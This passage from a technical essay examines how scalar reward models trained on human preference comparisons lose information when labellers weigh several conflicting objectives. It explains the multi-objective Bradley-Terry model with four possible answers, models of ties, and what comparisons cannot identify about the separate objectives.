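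The learned reward, plotted on the grid, looked like an average of the true objectives. Bianconi expected this, because the simulated labeller gave the objectives equal weight when stating a clear preference. A labeller who gave one objective more weight would have produced a different mixture. Either way, one reward map replaces the two or three maps of the true objectives, and nobody can recover the separate objectives from it.

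The training runs gave no sign of a problem. In one set of ten runs with three objectives, the final loss (the total penalty for poor predictions) varied only between 3,522.91 and 3,522.97. When Bianconi fitted a vector model to the same task with the same type of labeller, the loss varied between about 13,265 and 13,345. The totals are not comparable, since the vector model also had to predict the incomparable pairs, but the scalar fit was clearly more stable because its loss function is convex, so every run ends at the same minimum. That loss covers only the pairs Bianconi kept, so it cannot reflect what the discarded pairs contained.

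### When people take the place of objectives

Similar losses occur when every labeller has a clear ranking but the labellers disagree. Drago and colleagues point out that each labeller then corresponds to an objective, and one trajectory dominates another when the labellers unanimously prefer it. Most theoretical work on the limits of scalar rewards concerns this situation.

The Borda theorem applies directly because Siththaranjan and colleagues proved it for "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the answers but isn't given to the model, such as who gave them or which objective that person had in mind. Suppose 60% of labellers care only about safety and 40% only about speed. The table gives the share of labellers who prefer the trip in each row to the one in each column, counting ties as half.

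| Trip | over A | over B | over C | over D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 40% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| B | 60% | – | 60% | 80% | 67% |
| C | 0% | 40% | – | 70% | 37% |
| D | 0% | 20% | 30% | – | 17% |

Most labellers prefer B to A, but the fitted reward ranks A first. A is the second choice of the labellers who care about safety, while B ties for last among those who care about speed. One could defend A as a sensible compromise, but nobody chose this way of compromising. It also rewards dishonesty, since the safety-minded labellers could lower A's average to 40% and put B first by falsely ranking A last.

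Borda count also largely leaves out how strongly people prefer one option to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention it less. This slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the grant. The researchers proved that no algorithm can always rank options by their average utility from such comparisons alone. The standard fit ranks them correctly by this measure in some cases, such as when hidden context acts like random noise with the same distribution for every option.

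Borda count at least respects unanimity: if everyone prefers one option to another, the preferred option always ranks higher. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that this guarantee can fail when the reward has to be a linear function of fixed features, even when each labeller's ranking also comes from a linear function. Their result covers the Bradley-Terry model and a broad class of other methods that minimise a convex loss.

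For example, suppose each labeller compares every pair of four trips, and two-thirds of the labellers judge only by speed and one-third only by safety. K⁺ is slightly better than K on both objectives, so all the labellers prefer it. The last column gives the rewards from the best-fitting linear function of speed and safety, with K's reward set to zero.

| Trip | Speed | Safety | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
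| M | 8 | 1 | 0.86 |
| L | 3 | 8 | 0.42 |
| K | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| K⁺ | 2.1 | 12.1 | −0.02 |

The learned function subtracts about 0.09 for each point of speed and 0.13 for each point of safety, so it penalises both things labellers value. The comparisons among K, L and M largely determine how far apart their rewards should be, and a linear function can match those gaps only if both weights are negative. K and K⁺ are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds very little to the loss.

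Requiring positive weights would prevent the error, since a sum with positive weights never ranks a dominated trip above the trip that dominates it. But a designer can require this only if the model's inputs are the objectives themselves, and the features inside a language model aren't labelled "speed" or "safety".

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, showed that a more flexible reward function is not enough in general to solve this problem. They treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as voters, which brings their setting close to a single labeller with several objectives. For polynomials of any fixed degree, they construct a case in which the fitted reward reverses the only comparison on which the principles agree. The same can happen with small neural networks that have one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters.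 These reversals occur only when the model is too limited for its data, since a model that could give every response its own number would preserve any unanimous comparison.

Changing the data can help more. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that, under suitable assumptions, a linear reward respects unanimity if the differences between compared responses are all equally long and point in every direction equally often. Real datasets won't meet this condition exactly, but the result gives designers a reason to balance the comparisons they collect. Even then, the reward can contradict majority preferences.

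*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) measures how much a linear reward must be corrected to respect unanimous and majority preferences. The researchers add a separate correction to each response's reward and look for the smallest total correction that works. For example, if three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, no linear reward can rank the middle one first. If the reward equals the feature value, adding a little over 1 to the middle response's reward puts it first. These corrections cannot carry over to new responses, so the researchers also developed a method that reduces the errors of the linear part alone. On real data with separate labels from each annotator, this method violated 16% fewer unanimous or majority preferences than a linear Bradley-Terry model. The paper also corrects a minor error in the proof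 by Ge and colleagues.

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved a lower bound on how much worse a policy trained on one pooled reward is for a group than a policy trained on that group's own reward. The bound is proportional to ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the labellers and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. The factor 1 − η is 0.9 for a group that makes up a tenth of the labellers and 0.5 for one that makes up half, so if their preferences are equally distinctive, the smaller group has the larger bound. The proof assumes the Bradley-Terry model, bounded features and a penalty for moving far from the original language model.

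In an experiment with film reviews, most labellers wanted positive text and a minority wanted concise text. The trained model wrote very positive text and ignored conciseness. Part of the gap in what Chakraborty and colleagues call their impossibility result is unavoidable for any single policy, since groups that want different things cannot all get their ideal. Learning several rewards leaves the disagreement in place but lets a designer see it and either choose a compromise or train a separate policy for each group.

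### How often objectives conflict in real data

These theorems prove that such failures can happen, but not how often they do. Direct evidence is scarce because datasets rarely record that a pair is incomparable. In December 2025, Bianconi knew of no public preference dataset, in any field, that included incomparable pairs. Nasipuri and colleagues measured an improvement which shows that linear rewards break some shared preferences in practice, but it is a relative reduction, so we can't tell from it how many.

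Siththaranjan and colleagues provide indirect evidence from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of conversations with an AI assistant, each with two possible final replies. Labellers judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply.

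| Training data | Prefers the harmful reply to a jailbreak | Agrees with labellers on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

A harmful reply is often more helpful in a narrow sense than a refusal, so the two objectives conflict on these prompts. The pooled model favours the harmful reply a quarter of the time. The researchers deliberately chose prompts that cause this conflict, so the figure doesn't measure how often the objectives conflict in ordinary conversations.

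They also trained models that give each reply a range of possible utilities instead of one number. They used these models to estimate how much of the variation in utility is explained by the reply itself and how much by hidden context. In one version, the reply explained 89% of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. A second version gave lower figures (63%, 53% and 41%) but the same pattern. Mixing the objectives clearly adds disagreement that a single number cannot represent. However, these percentages do not measure how many pairs of replies involve a conflict, because no labeller judged the same pair by both standards.

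The pooled answers still contained some of the lost information. When the researchers scored each reply by the low end of its range, the second version preferred the harmful reply to only 13.4% of the jailbreaks and agreed with labellers on helpfulness 66.2% of the time. The model was not given the objective each labeller had used.

### Whether one number can be enough

The main theoretical defence of scalar rewards is the reward hypothesis, associated with the computer scientist Richard Sutton. According to this hypothesis, any goal can be understood as maximising the average total of a single reward signal. If this is right, a labeller with several objectives still has one overall goal, which a single reward could capture.

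*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) proves that, given certain assumptions about what the reward hypothesis means, it holds for Markov rewards if and only if a person's preferences satisfy five axioms. Markov rewards depend on what happens at the current step and not on the earlier history. Four of the axioms are the standard ones of von Neumann and Morgenstern, including completeness, and the fifth concerns how outcomes at different times combine.

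By this result, one number loses nothing if a labeller can rank every pair and meets the other axioms, however many considerations went into the ranking. But a labeller who finds A and B incomparable violates completeness, so no scalar reward represents that person's preferences. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that designers who write down a scalar reward impose all five axioms on their goal and should ask whether that is appropriate.

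Evidence on human choice gives the scalar view some support, because people can rank most of the pairs they see. If labelling trajectories is similar, a scalar model will fit most answers. But the few pairs that people cannot rank are probably those in which objectives conflict, and discarding them removes the cases where the model's hidden weights on the objectives matter most.

A scalar reward cannot express some goals even when preferences are complete. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express and gave efficient algorithms for detecting them. Suppose an agent turns left or right twice, and the goal is to turn the same way both times. If each turn earns its own reward, the totals for left-left and right-right have the same sum as the totals for left-right and right-left, because each sum includes every reward once. Left-left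 and right-right therefore cannot both earn more than left-right and right-left. A vector reward has the same problem on every component, because each component also adds up rewards from separate steps.

Using one number does cause other failures. Drago and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, which showed that scalar Markov rewards cannot express most multi-objective tasks. For example, a taxi company might want to maximize the lower of its average speed and average safety scores. Always driving trip A gives averages of (6, 2), and always driving trip B gives (2, 6), so the lower score is 2 either way. Choosing between them by coin toss gives (4, 4), which raises the lower score to 4. But under any scalar reward, the coin toss earns the average of what A and B earn, so it can never beat both. The company can express this goal if it keeps the two scores separate.

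An agent can act without a complete ranking of its options, which weakens the practical argument that it needs a scalar reward because it eventually has to act. The car must take one route even if the passenger considers the routes incomparable, but Amartya Sen argued in 1997 that someone with incomplete preferences can rationally choose any option that no other option dominates, which here means A or B. If a passenger wants to decide by putting a weight on speed, a designer who kept both scores can apply that weight and use a different one for the next passenger. With a single fitted number, the weight is already fixed, and the designer may not know what it is.

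## A probability model with four possible answers

To learn a reward vector, an algorithm needs a rule that uses the difference vector δ to give a probability to each of the labeller's four possible answers. The Bradley-Terry model similarly relates a labeller's answers to a difference in scalar utility. Drago and colleagues list what a rule for δ should predict and then propose one, the multi-objective Bradley-Terry (MOBT) model.

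### What the model should predict

The basic requirements concern extreme cases, and they fix only which answer is the most likely:

- If the first trajectory is ahead by the same amount on every objective, "first is better" must become the most likely answer as that amount grows without limit. If it is behind by the same amount on every objective, "second is better" must.
- As all the differences shrink to zero, "equal" must become the most likely answer.
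- If the differences are all the same size but have mixed signs, "incomparable" must become the most likely answer as they grow without limit.

Bianconi's earlier thesis set stricter conditions. The probability of the right answer had to reach 1 in each of these cases, and the probability of "incomparable" had to be exactly zero whenever the trajectories differed by the same amount on every objective. A labeller who compared a trajectory with itself would then always answer "equal". No formula that gives every answer a nonzero probability can meet these conditions, and labellers do make mistakes, so the later version is easier to defend.

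The third requirement covers only differences of equal size, so it does not determine how a labeller should compare two trips when the faster one is ten points better on speed and one point worse on safety. Strict dominance makes such a pair incomparable, but a model can meet the requirements and still predict a preference for the faster trip.

Drago and colleagues add two optional requirements. Symmetry means that showing the trajectories in the opposite order swaps the probabilities of "first is better" and "second is better" and leaves the other two unchanged. Dominance compliance means that when one trajectory dominates the other, a preference for the dominating trajectory must be more likely than "incomparable" and more likely than the opposite preference. It need not be more likely than "equal", because a trajectory can dominate another by a tiny margin, and "equal" must be the most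 likely answer when the differences are tiny.

### Four scores

The MOBT model gives each answer a score and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax. This means raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total of all four, so the answer with the highest score is the most likely. Write S for the sum of the components of δ, which is the difference in aggregate utility. Write c for the conflict part, which is what remains of δ after subtracting its mean from every component, and ‖c‖ for the length of c. The scores are:

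| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| first is better | S/2 |
| second is better | −S/2 |
| equal | α |
| incomparable | γ‖c‖ + β |

The first two scores differ by S, so "first is better" is e^S times as likely as "second is better". The Bradley-Terry model gives the same odds for a utility gap of S. When the labeller states a clear preference, they therefore choose like a Bradley-Terry labeller who adds up the objectives.

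The score for "equal" is constant, so "equal" is the most likely answer only when the other scores are low, which happens when the trajectories are nearly the same. The constant β sets the labeller's tendency to answer "incomparable" when there is no conflict. The conflict sensitivity γ, which must be positive, sets how much each unit of conflict increases that tendency.

The length of c measures conflict because it is the distance from δ to the nearest point where the objectives agree completely. With two objectives, δ can be plotted as a point, with the difference in speed on the horizontal axis and the difference in safety on the vertical axis. The two differences are equal on the diagonal line through the origin, so the objectives agree there about which trajectory is better and by how much. The point on this line nearest to δ has both coordinates equal to the mean of δ. For δ = (4, 1),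 that point is (2.5, 2.5). Subtracting it from δ gives the conflict part, c = (1.5, −1.5), whose length is √(1.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.12.

Moving along the diagonal changes only the aggregate utility, and moving at right angles to it changes only the amount of conflict. Among points of a given length, those of the form (x, −x), where one objective gains exactly what the other loses, are farthest from the diagonal. The same construction works with any number of objectives d, and the distance equals √d times the standard deviation of the components of δ.

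This example compares the fast trip A = (6, 2) with the careful trip B = (2, 6), using γ = 0.5, α = 1 and β = 0. The difference is δ = (4, −4), so S = 0 and both preferences score 0. The mean is also 0, so the conflict part is δ itself, with length √32 = 5.66, and "incomparable" scores 2.83. Raising e to the four scores gives 1, 1, 2.72 and 16.92, which add up to 21.64, so the probability of "incomparable" is 16.92/21.64 = 0.78. The table gives the results for this pair and four others.

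| Pair | δ | First is better | Second is better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (4, −4) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| A and D | (4, 1) | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| A and C | (1, 1) | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| large gain, small loss | (5, −1) | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| identical trips | (0, 0) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.17 |

The third row shows why dominance compliance leaves "equal" out. A is better than C by only one point on each objective, so the labeller is as likely to call them equal as to prefer A.

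In the last row, a labeller who sees the same trip twice calls the two equal less than half the time, which looks odd. Raising α to 4 would increase that probability to 0.95, but the labeller would also call A and D equal 78% of the time, although A is much faster and slightly safer. Modelling a sharper labeller requires larger utilities as well as a larger α. As in the Bradley-Terry model, the scale of the utilities represents how decisive the labeller is.

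### A softer version of dominance

The fourth row of the table lies close to a boundary. To find it, suppose the first trajectory gains g on one objective and loses l on the other, with g larger than l. The preference score is (g − l)/2. The conflict part has length (g + l)/√2, so with β = 0 the preference stays ahead of "incomparable" as long as

(g − l)/2 > γ(g + l)/√2, which means l/g < (1 − √2·γ)/(1 + √2·γ).

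For γ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.29/1.71 = 0.17, so the labeller is more likely to prefer the first trajectory than to call the pair incomparable if the loss is less than about 17% of the gain. In the pair (5, −1), the loss is 20% of the gain, so "incomparable" is slightly more likely. For a gain of 10 points and a loss of 0.01 points, the probability of a preference is 0.80.

The tolerance for losses depends on γ. The last column of the next table gives the share of pairs for which a preference is more likely than "incomparable", assuming δ is equally likely to point in any direction.

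| γ | Largest tolerated loss, as a share of the gain | Pairs where preference leads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75% | 91% |
| 0.25 | 48% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 61% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 55% |
| 0.707 | 0% | 50% |

At γ = 1/√2 (about 0.707), the tolerance disappears and the boundary coincides with strict dominance. Above that value, "incomparable" can be more likely than a preference even when one trajectory dominates the other. As γ approaches zero, the labeller accepts almost any trade that increases the total. MOBT can therefore describe labellers whose rule lies between strict dominance and a plain sum. The people in the choice experiments ranked most of the pairs they saw, which suggests a low γ would describe them better than a high one.

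A negative β makes the labeller more willing to overlook small conflicts. With β = −1, the probability of preferring the first trajectory for the pair (5, −1) rises to 0.56, and the probability of "incomparable" drops to 0.23. But β is constant, while the other scores grow with the differences, so for (50, −10), which has the same proportions, "incomparable" is again more likely than a preference.

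This flexibility requires a common unit for the objectives because MOBT, unlike Pareto dominance, adds points of speed to points of safety and compares the size of a gain with the size of a loss. The learned utilities provide that unit, and they are larger for objectives that matter more to the labeller. A MOBT labeller therefore has a rate of exchange between the objectives, and uses it whenever the gain and the loss differ enough in size.

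### Why four objectives are too many

With two objectives, any γ between 0 and 0.707 satisfies all the requirements, provided α is positive and β is zero or negative. More objectives narrow the range from both ends.

The lower limit comes from the requirement on mixed signs. The hardest case is one in which a single objective opposes all the others, because the total then favours one trajectory strongly. If the first trajectory is one point ahead on d − 1 objectives and one point behind on the last, its preference score is (d − 2)/2 and the conflict part has length 2√((d − 1)/d). For "incomparable" to win as the differences grow, γ must be greater than the first number divided by the second:

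γ > (d − 2)√d / (4√(d − 1)).

The upper limit comes from dominance compliance. Its hardest case is a trajectory that is better on one objective and equal on all the rest. With a one-point lead, the preference score is 1/2 and the conflict part has length √((d − 1)/d), so the preference stays ahead only if

γ < √d / (2√(d − 1)).

| Objectives | γ must be above | γ must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.707 |
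| 3 | 0.306 | 0.612 |
| 4 | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| 5 | 0.839 | 0.559 |
| 10 | 2.108 | 0.527 |

With four or more objectives, no value works. With four, for example, the first trajectory dominates if δ = (2, 0, 0, 0), and the objectives conflict if δ = (1, 1, 1, −1). In both cases the components add up to 2 and the conflict part has length √3, so each of the four scores is the same for both pairs, and MOBT gives the pairs identical probabilities. This remains true when both vectors are multiplied by a large number, but to meet the requirements, the model must then predict a preference for the first pair and "incomparable" for the second.

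Drago and colleagues trace the problem to the standard deviation, which measures how much the differences vary in size but not whether their signs disagree. For example, the vector (2, 0, 0, 0) has a large spread although no objective favours the second trajectory. With two objectives, a suitable γ can correct for this because vectors with mixed signs are always farther from the diagonal, relative to their length, than vectors without. But with more objectives, the two groups overlap.

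The model still works with three objectives, but it allows a narrower range of tolerated losses. If β is zero and the trajectories tie on the third objective, the lower limit on γ limits the tolerated loss on the second objective to 38% of the gain on the first, whereas with two objectives it can approach 100%. The tolerance also depends on how many objectives improve. At γ = 0.5, a gain on one objective outweighs a loss on another of up to 13% of its size when the third is tied. If two objectives gain equally, the tolerated loss on the third rises to 65% of each gain.

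With more than three objectives, a designer cannot satisfy both the requirements on extreme cases and dominance compliance. Drago and colleagues treat the requirements on extreme cases as basic and dominance compliance as an extra. With five objectives, γ must be above 0.839. If γ = 0.9, with α = 1 and β = 0 as before, and one trajectory is five points better on one objective and equal on the other four, the probability of "incomparable" is 0.79 and the probability of preferring the better trajectory is only 0.17. The model would therefore be a poor fit for a labeller who simply picks the better trajectory in such cases.

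The driving task alone has more than three objectives. A designer could group them, for example by combining fuel and wear into one cost, but each grouping fixes a trade-off between the objectives it combines, which the reward vector was meant to avoid.

### Models of ties

With a single objective, δ is one number and equals its own mean, so the conflict part is zero and the score for "incomparable" is just β. Setting β to minus infinity removes that answer. The remaining three probabilities are

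P(first is better) = e^(δ/2) / (e^(δ/2) + e^(−δ/2) + ν),

P(second is better) = e^(−δ/2) / (e^(δ/2) + e^(−δ/2) + ν),

P(equal) = ν / (e^(δ/2) + e^(−δ/2) + ν),

where ν = e^α. Roger Davidson published this model of ties in 1970. If α is also minus infinity, then ν is zero, ties disappear, and the first formula becomes σ(δ), the Bradley-Terry model. MOBT halves the sum in its preference scores so that this reduction is exact.

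Davidson was responding to Rao and Kupper's threshold model. In that model, the probability of preferring the first item is σ(δ − η), where η is the threshold, the probability of preferring the second is σ(−δ − η), and the remaining probability is that of a tie.

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares the two models with each set so that equally good items tie half the time, which gives ν = 2 and η = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. For a utility gap of 2, the models differ as follows.

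| Model | First is better | Second is better | Tie | Odds of first against second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.88 | 0.12 | – | 7.4 |
| Davidson | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.39 | 7.4 |
| Rao and Kupper | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 16.5 |

Davidson's model keeps the Bradley-Terry odds because it follows an axiom of R. Duncan Luce, under which the odds between two options depend only on their own strengths and not on the other available answers. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) extends the model to choices among more than two items while keeping its main properties. Likewise, allowing the answer "incomparable" in MOBT makes both preferences less likely but does not change the odds between them.

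Experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that giving a non-preference its own probability is useful in practice. They trained language models for translation and summarisation with direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons without first fitting a separate reward. They treated two responses as tied when automatic scores rated them nearly equal. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary training, which treats one response in each pair as the winner, made the results worse. Adding them no longer made the results worse when the researchers replaced the Bradley-Terry model with either model of ties.

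*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also reports benefits from modelling ties, but lists the lack of human-labelled data with ties as a limitation, because such data are slow and expensive to collect. A dataset with both ties and incomparable pairs would also require labellers to distinguish between the two.

*EigenBench* (2025) combines Davidson's model with vectors but doesn't add a fourth answer. It compares language models by how well their behaviour fits a written set of values, using language models as judges. Each compared model gets a vector of scores on several hidden aspects of those values, and each judge gets a vector of weights. The judge's weighted sum of the scores then goes into Davidson's formula. Judges can disagree because their weights differ, but each judge reduces the vector to one number before answering, so a judge that can't choose because two aspects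 conflict can only declare a tie.

### Three earlier versions

MOBT was developed from three models in Bianconi's thesis, all of which use a softmax. Like MOBT, Model A measures conflict by distance from the diagonal. Its score for "first is better" is S/√d, and its score for "incomparable" is ‖c‖ minus a learned constant. If we rescale the utilities so that the preference scores match, Model A becomes MOBT with γ fixed at √d/2.

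With two objectives this is 0.707, the value at which no loss is tolerable. Bianconi noticed the effect and introduced the constant partly to correct it, so that a labeller could accept a small loss for a large gain. With three objectives the fixed value is 0.866, which is too high for dominance compliance. With seven or more it is too low for the requirement on mixed signs. For example, if the first trajectory is one point ahead on six objectives and one point behind on the seventh, Model A gives the preference a score of 1.89 and "incomparable" a score of at most 1.85.

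MOBT makes γ an explicit parameter, so a designer can choose a value that suits the number of objectives. The choice of γ affects whether the utilities agree with Pareto dominance. It does not let the model fit more patterns of answers, because enlarging the conflict parts of the utilities has the same effect as raising γ.

Model B scores sign patterns directly. Two objectives give four patterns: (+, +), (−, −), (+, −) and (−, +). A pattern's score is the sum of the components of δ, each multiplied by its sign in the pattern, so (+, −) scores δ₁ − δ₂. The first two patterns represent the two preferences. The other two both represent "incomparable", and the model adds their probabilities. "Equal" again has a constant score.

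With d objectives there are 2^d − 2 mixed patterns, which makes 1,022 for ten objectives and more than a million for twenty. Bianconi regards this cost as the reason to prefer Model A, whose cost grows only in proportion to d. But Model B need not go through the patterns one by one, because the sum over all 2^d patterns factorises:

sum of e^(score) over all patterns = (e^(δ₁) + e^(−δ₁)) × … × (e^(δ_d) + e^(−δ_d)).

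Subtracting the terms for the two preferences leaves the total for "incomparable", so the calculation needs only d factors.

If we leave out the answer "equal", the same formula gives the probability of "first is better" in Model B as the product of σ(2δᵢ) over all the objectives. It is as if the labeller made a separate Bradley-Terry comparison on each objective and stated a preference only when all of them agreed.

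Models A and B can differ sharply when there are more than two objectives, although Bianconi describes them as equally expressive. With two objectives the description is nearly true, and in a fitting experiment each model could closely approximate the other. For example, with five objectives and δ = (30, 2, 2, 2, 2), the first trajectory is better on every objective. MOBT with γ = 0.9 gives "incomparable" a probability of 0.97, because the lead on the first objective is so much larger than the others. Model B gives a preference for the first trajectory a probability of 0.93, because a lead of two points is enough to settle the comparison on each of the other objectives.

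Model B instead works poorly with ties. If the trajectories differ on one objective and are equal on the other four, the model treats each of those four comparisons as a coin toss, so all four favour the better trajectory only one time in 16. It also treats two identical trajectories as incomparable unless the score for "equal" is high, because with five objectives, 30 mixed patterns count towards "incomparable". Bianconi adds a learnable bonus for the two preferences, which reduces the first problem but not the second.

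Model C drops some of the requirements to obtain a convex loss, which keeps the fitting algorithm from getting stuck in a poor solution. A softmax has a convex loss if every score is a linear function of δ. The preference scores are already linear, but distance from the diagonal is not, because it rises on both sides of the diagonal. Bianconi found that its best linear approximation over a range centred on zero is a constant. "Incomparable" and "equal" would then both have constant scores and be indistinguishable, so Model C keeps only one of them.

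The remaining scores depend on δ only through its sum. A and B have the same total, so Model C gives that pair the same probabilities as two identical trips. The data therefore cannot be used to distinguish speed from safety. Bianconi showed that the loss responds in the same way to a change in any objective's reward, so each training step adjusts all the rewards equally. The learned objectives tend to match each other, whatever the true ones are.

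Bianconi identifies Model C with the Rao-Kupper model, but Model C uses Davidson's formula, applied to the aggregate utility and with "incomparable" in place of the tie. It is therefore a scalar model, even though it is written with several components. A model that doesn't reduce to a scalar one is harder to fit, because Drago and colleagues proved that no model of two or more objectives can meet their basic requirements and also have a loss that is convex in δ for every answer.

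## What comparisons cannot reveal about the separate objectives

An algorithm can predict a labeller's answers perfectly and still learn the wrong objectives. MOBT depends on a difference vector δ only through the sum of its components, S, and the length of its conflict part multiplied by the conflict sensitivity, γ‖c‖. If two reward vectors give the same S and γ‖c‖ for every pair of trajectories, each of the four answers has the same probability under both, and no number of comparisons can tell them apart.

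Comparisons leave some harmless ambiguity even in a scalar reward. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that the Bradley-Terry model determines the utilities of a fixed set of items only up to an added constant, and only if chains of wins connect every item to every other. More generally, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions often fit the same data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. With several objectives, the reward vectors that fit the data can differ on which trajectories dominate which.

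### What the answers determine

Suppose we know the exact probability of each answer for a pair. The logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities is the difference between their scores, so

ln(P(first is better) / P(second is better)) = S,

ln(P(equal) / P(second is better)) = α + S/2,

ln(P(incomparable) / P(second is better)) = γ‖c‖ + β + S/2.

These equations give us S, α and the sum γ‖c‖ + β. The probabilities contain no other information about δ.

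Drago and colleagues assume that the labeller follows MOBT and that each trajectory has k known features, such as the number of times the car brakes hard. Each objective is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights. Drago and colleagues prove that if such pairs are varied enough, unlimited answers determine α, β and the aggregate utility of every trajectory, but determine the conflict parts only up to the changes in this table.

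| Objectives | What the answers leave open |
|---|---|
| 1 | nothing, since there is no conflict part |
| 2 | the scale of the conflict parts, and which objective is which |
| 3 or more | the scale of the conflict parts, and any rotation or reflection of them that leaves the sum of the objectives unchanged |

To be varied enough, the comparisons must include pairs that differ in more than one feature, and they must cover enough different feature differences. This is because the squared length of the conflict part is a quadratic function of the feature differences. With two features it has the form p·x₁² + q·x₁x₂ + r·x₂², where x₁ and x₂ are the differences. Pairs that differ in only one feature can determine p and r, but determining q requires a pair that differs in both. With k features there are k(k + 1)/2 coefficients, and the labeller must see at least that many different feature differences.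 For 25 features that is 325, compared with 25 for a scalar Bradley-Terry reward.

The pairs must also make it possible to distinguish β from γ‖c‖. Two pairs whose features differ in the same direction, but by twice as much in one pair, do this because γ‖c‖ doubles while β stays the same. Pairs with identical features also work, because their conflict part c is zero and β can be estimated directly from the answers. Reversing the order of a pair doesn't help, because the length of c stays the same.

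### A conflict part without a scale

The difference δ = (5, −1) has a mean of 2 and a conflict part of (3, −3). Halving the conflict part and adding the mean back gives (3.5, 0.5). The sum is still 4, and if we also double γ, all four scores stay the same. With α = 1 and β = 0, the probabilities are:

| γ | δ | First is better | Second is better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | (5, −1) | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
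| 0.5 | (3.5, 0.5) | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

In the first row, one trip is much faster but slightly less safe, and the labeller is fairly relaxed about such trade-offs. In the second row, the same trip is better on both objectives, and the labeller is stricter. Both values of γ satisfy all the requirements for two objectives, so the requirements do not determine which description is right.

The change of scale applies to every trajectory. If we cut the conflict parts of the four car trips to a quarter and multiply γ by four, B = (2, 6) becomes (3.5, 4.5) and C = (5, 1) becomes (3.5, 2.5). B now dominates C, although C is actually the faster trip. A and B have the same total, so they remain incomparable at any scale.

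Drago and colleagues handle this by fixing γ before fitting the model, which does not reduce accuracy. They recommend a value at least as large as the labeller's own γ, if the designer knows an upper limit for that γ. Too large a value shrinks the conflict parts and pulls the components of δ towards their mean. By itself, this can make a real conflict look like dominance, but it cannot make real dominance look like conflict. Too small a value has the opposite effect.

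The earlier requirements on MOBT narrow the range somewhat. With three objectives, γ must lie between 0.306 and 0.612 if the labeller meets those requirements, so the designer knows the scale to within a factor of two. With two objectives, γ can still be arbitrarily close to zero, so the real conflicts could be many times larger than the learned ones.

Other models with an unknown sensitivity have the same problem. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives each labeller a trust parameter that multiplies the reward difference in a Bradley-Terry model. Doubling the reward and halving every trust parameter leaves all the probabilities unchanged. So does reversing the signs of the reward and every trust parameter, which makes good trajectories appear bad and honest labellers appear to prefer the worse ones.

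### Rotating the objectives

Even if we know the scale, a second ambiguity remains. For each pair of trajectories, the answers give the distance between their conflict parts. Recovering the conflict parts from these distances is like drawing a map from a table of distances between cities. The table fixes the shape of the map, but we can still turn the map or flip it over.

With two objectives, every conflict part has the form (x, −x), so they all lie on one line. This line can only be flipped, which swaps the objectives and turns (5, −1) into (−1, 5). The swap affects every pair in the same way and preserves every dominance relation. The designer can usually tell which component is speed by checking which trips score highest on each.

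With three objectives, the conflict parts lie in a plane, and the map can rotate them by any angle. A half-turn reverses every conflict part, which replaces each component of δ with twice the mean minus that component. The matrix for this is (2/3)·11ᵀ − I, where 1 is a column of three ones and I is the identity matrix. It turns (1, 0, 0) into (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). Both vectors sum to 1 and have a conflict part of length 0.82, so MOBT gives them identical probabilities. But a trip that was faster and equal on the other two objectives now seems slower and better on those two.

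| True δ (speed, safety, comfort) | True relation | δ after a half-turn | Apparent relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0) | first dominates | (−1, 2, 2) | incomparable |
| (−1, 2, 2) | incomparable | (3, 0, 0) | first dominates |
| (3, 3, 0) | first dominates | (1, 1, 4) | first dominates |
| (2, −2, 0) | incomparable | (−2, 2, 0) | incomparable |

The learned objectives are now mixtures of the real ones. The first component, for example, is two-thirds of safety plus two-thirds of comfort minus a third of speed. Each component penalises something the labeller values, but the three still add up to the correct total.

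Smaller rotations cause the same problem. A rotation of 10 degrees changes (1, 0, 0) into about (0.99, 0.11, −0.10). Every rotation or reflection that does more than relabel the objectives makes a gain on a single objective look like a conflict. These transformations preserve the sum of the components and the sum of their squares, both of which are 1 for (1, 0, 0). If no component of the transformed vector were negative, each would lie between 0 and 1 and would exceed its own square unless it was 0 or 1. The two sums could then be equal only if one component was 1 and the others were 0.

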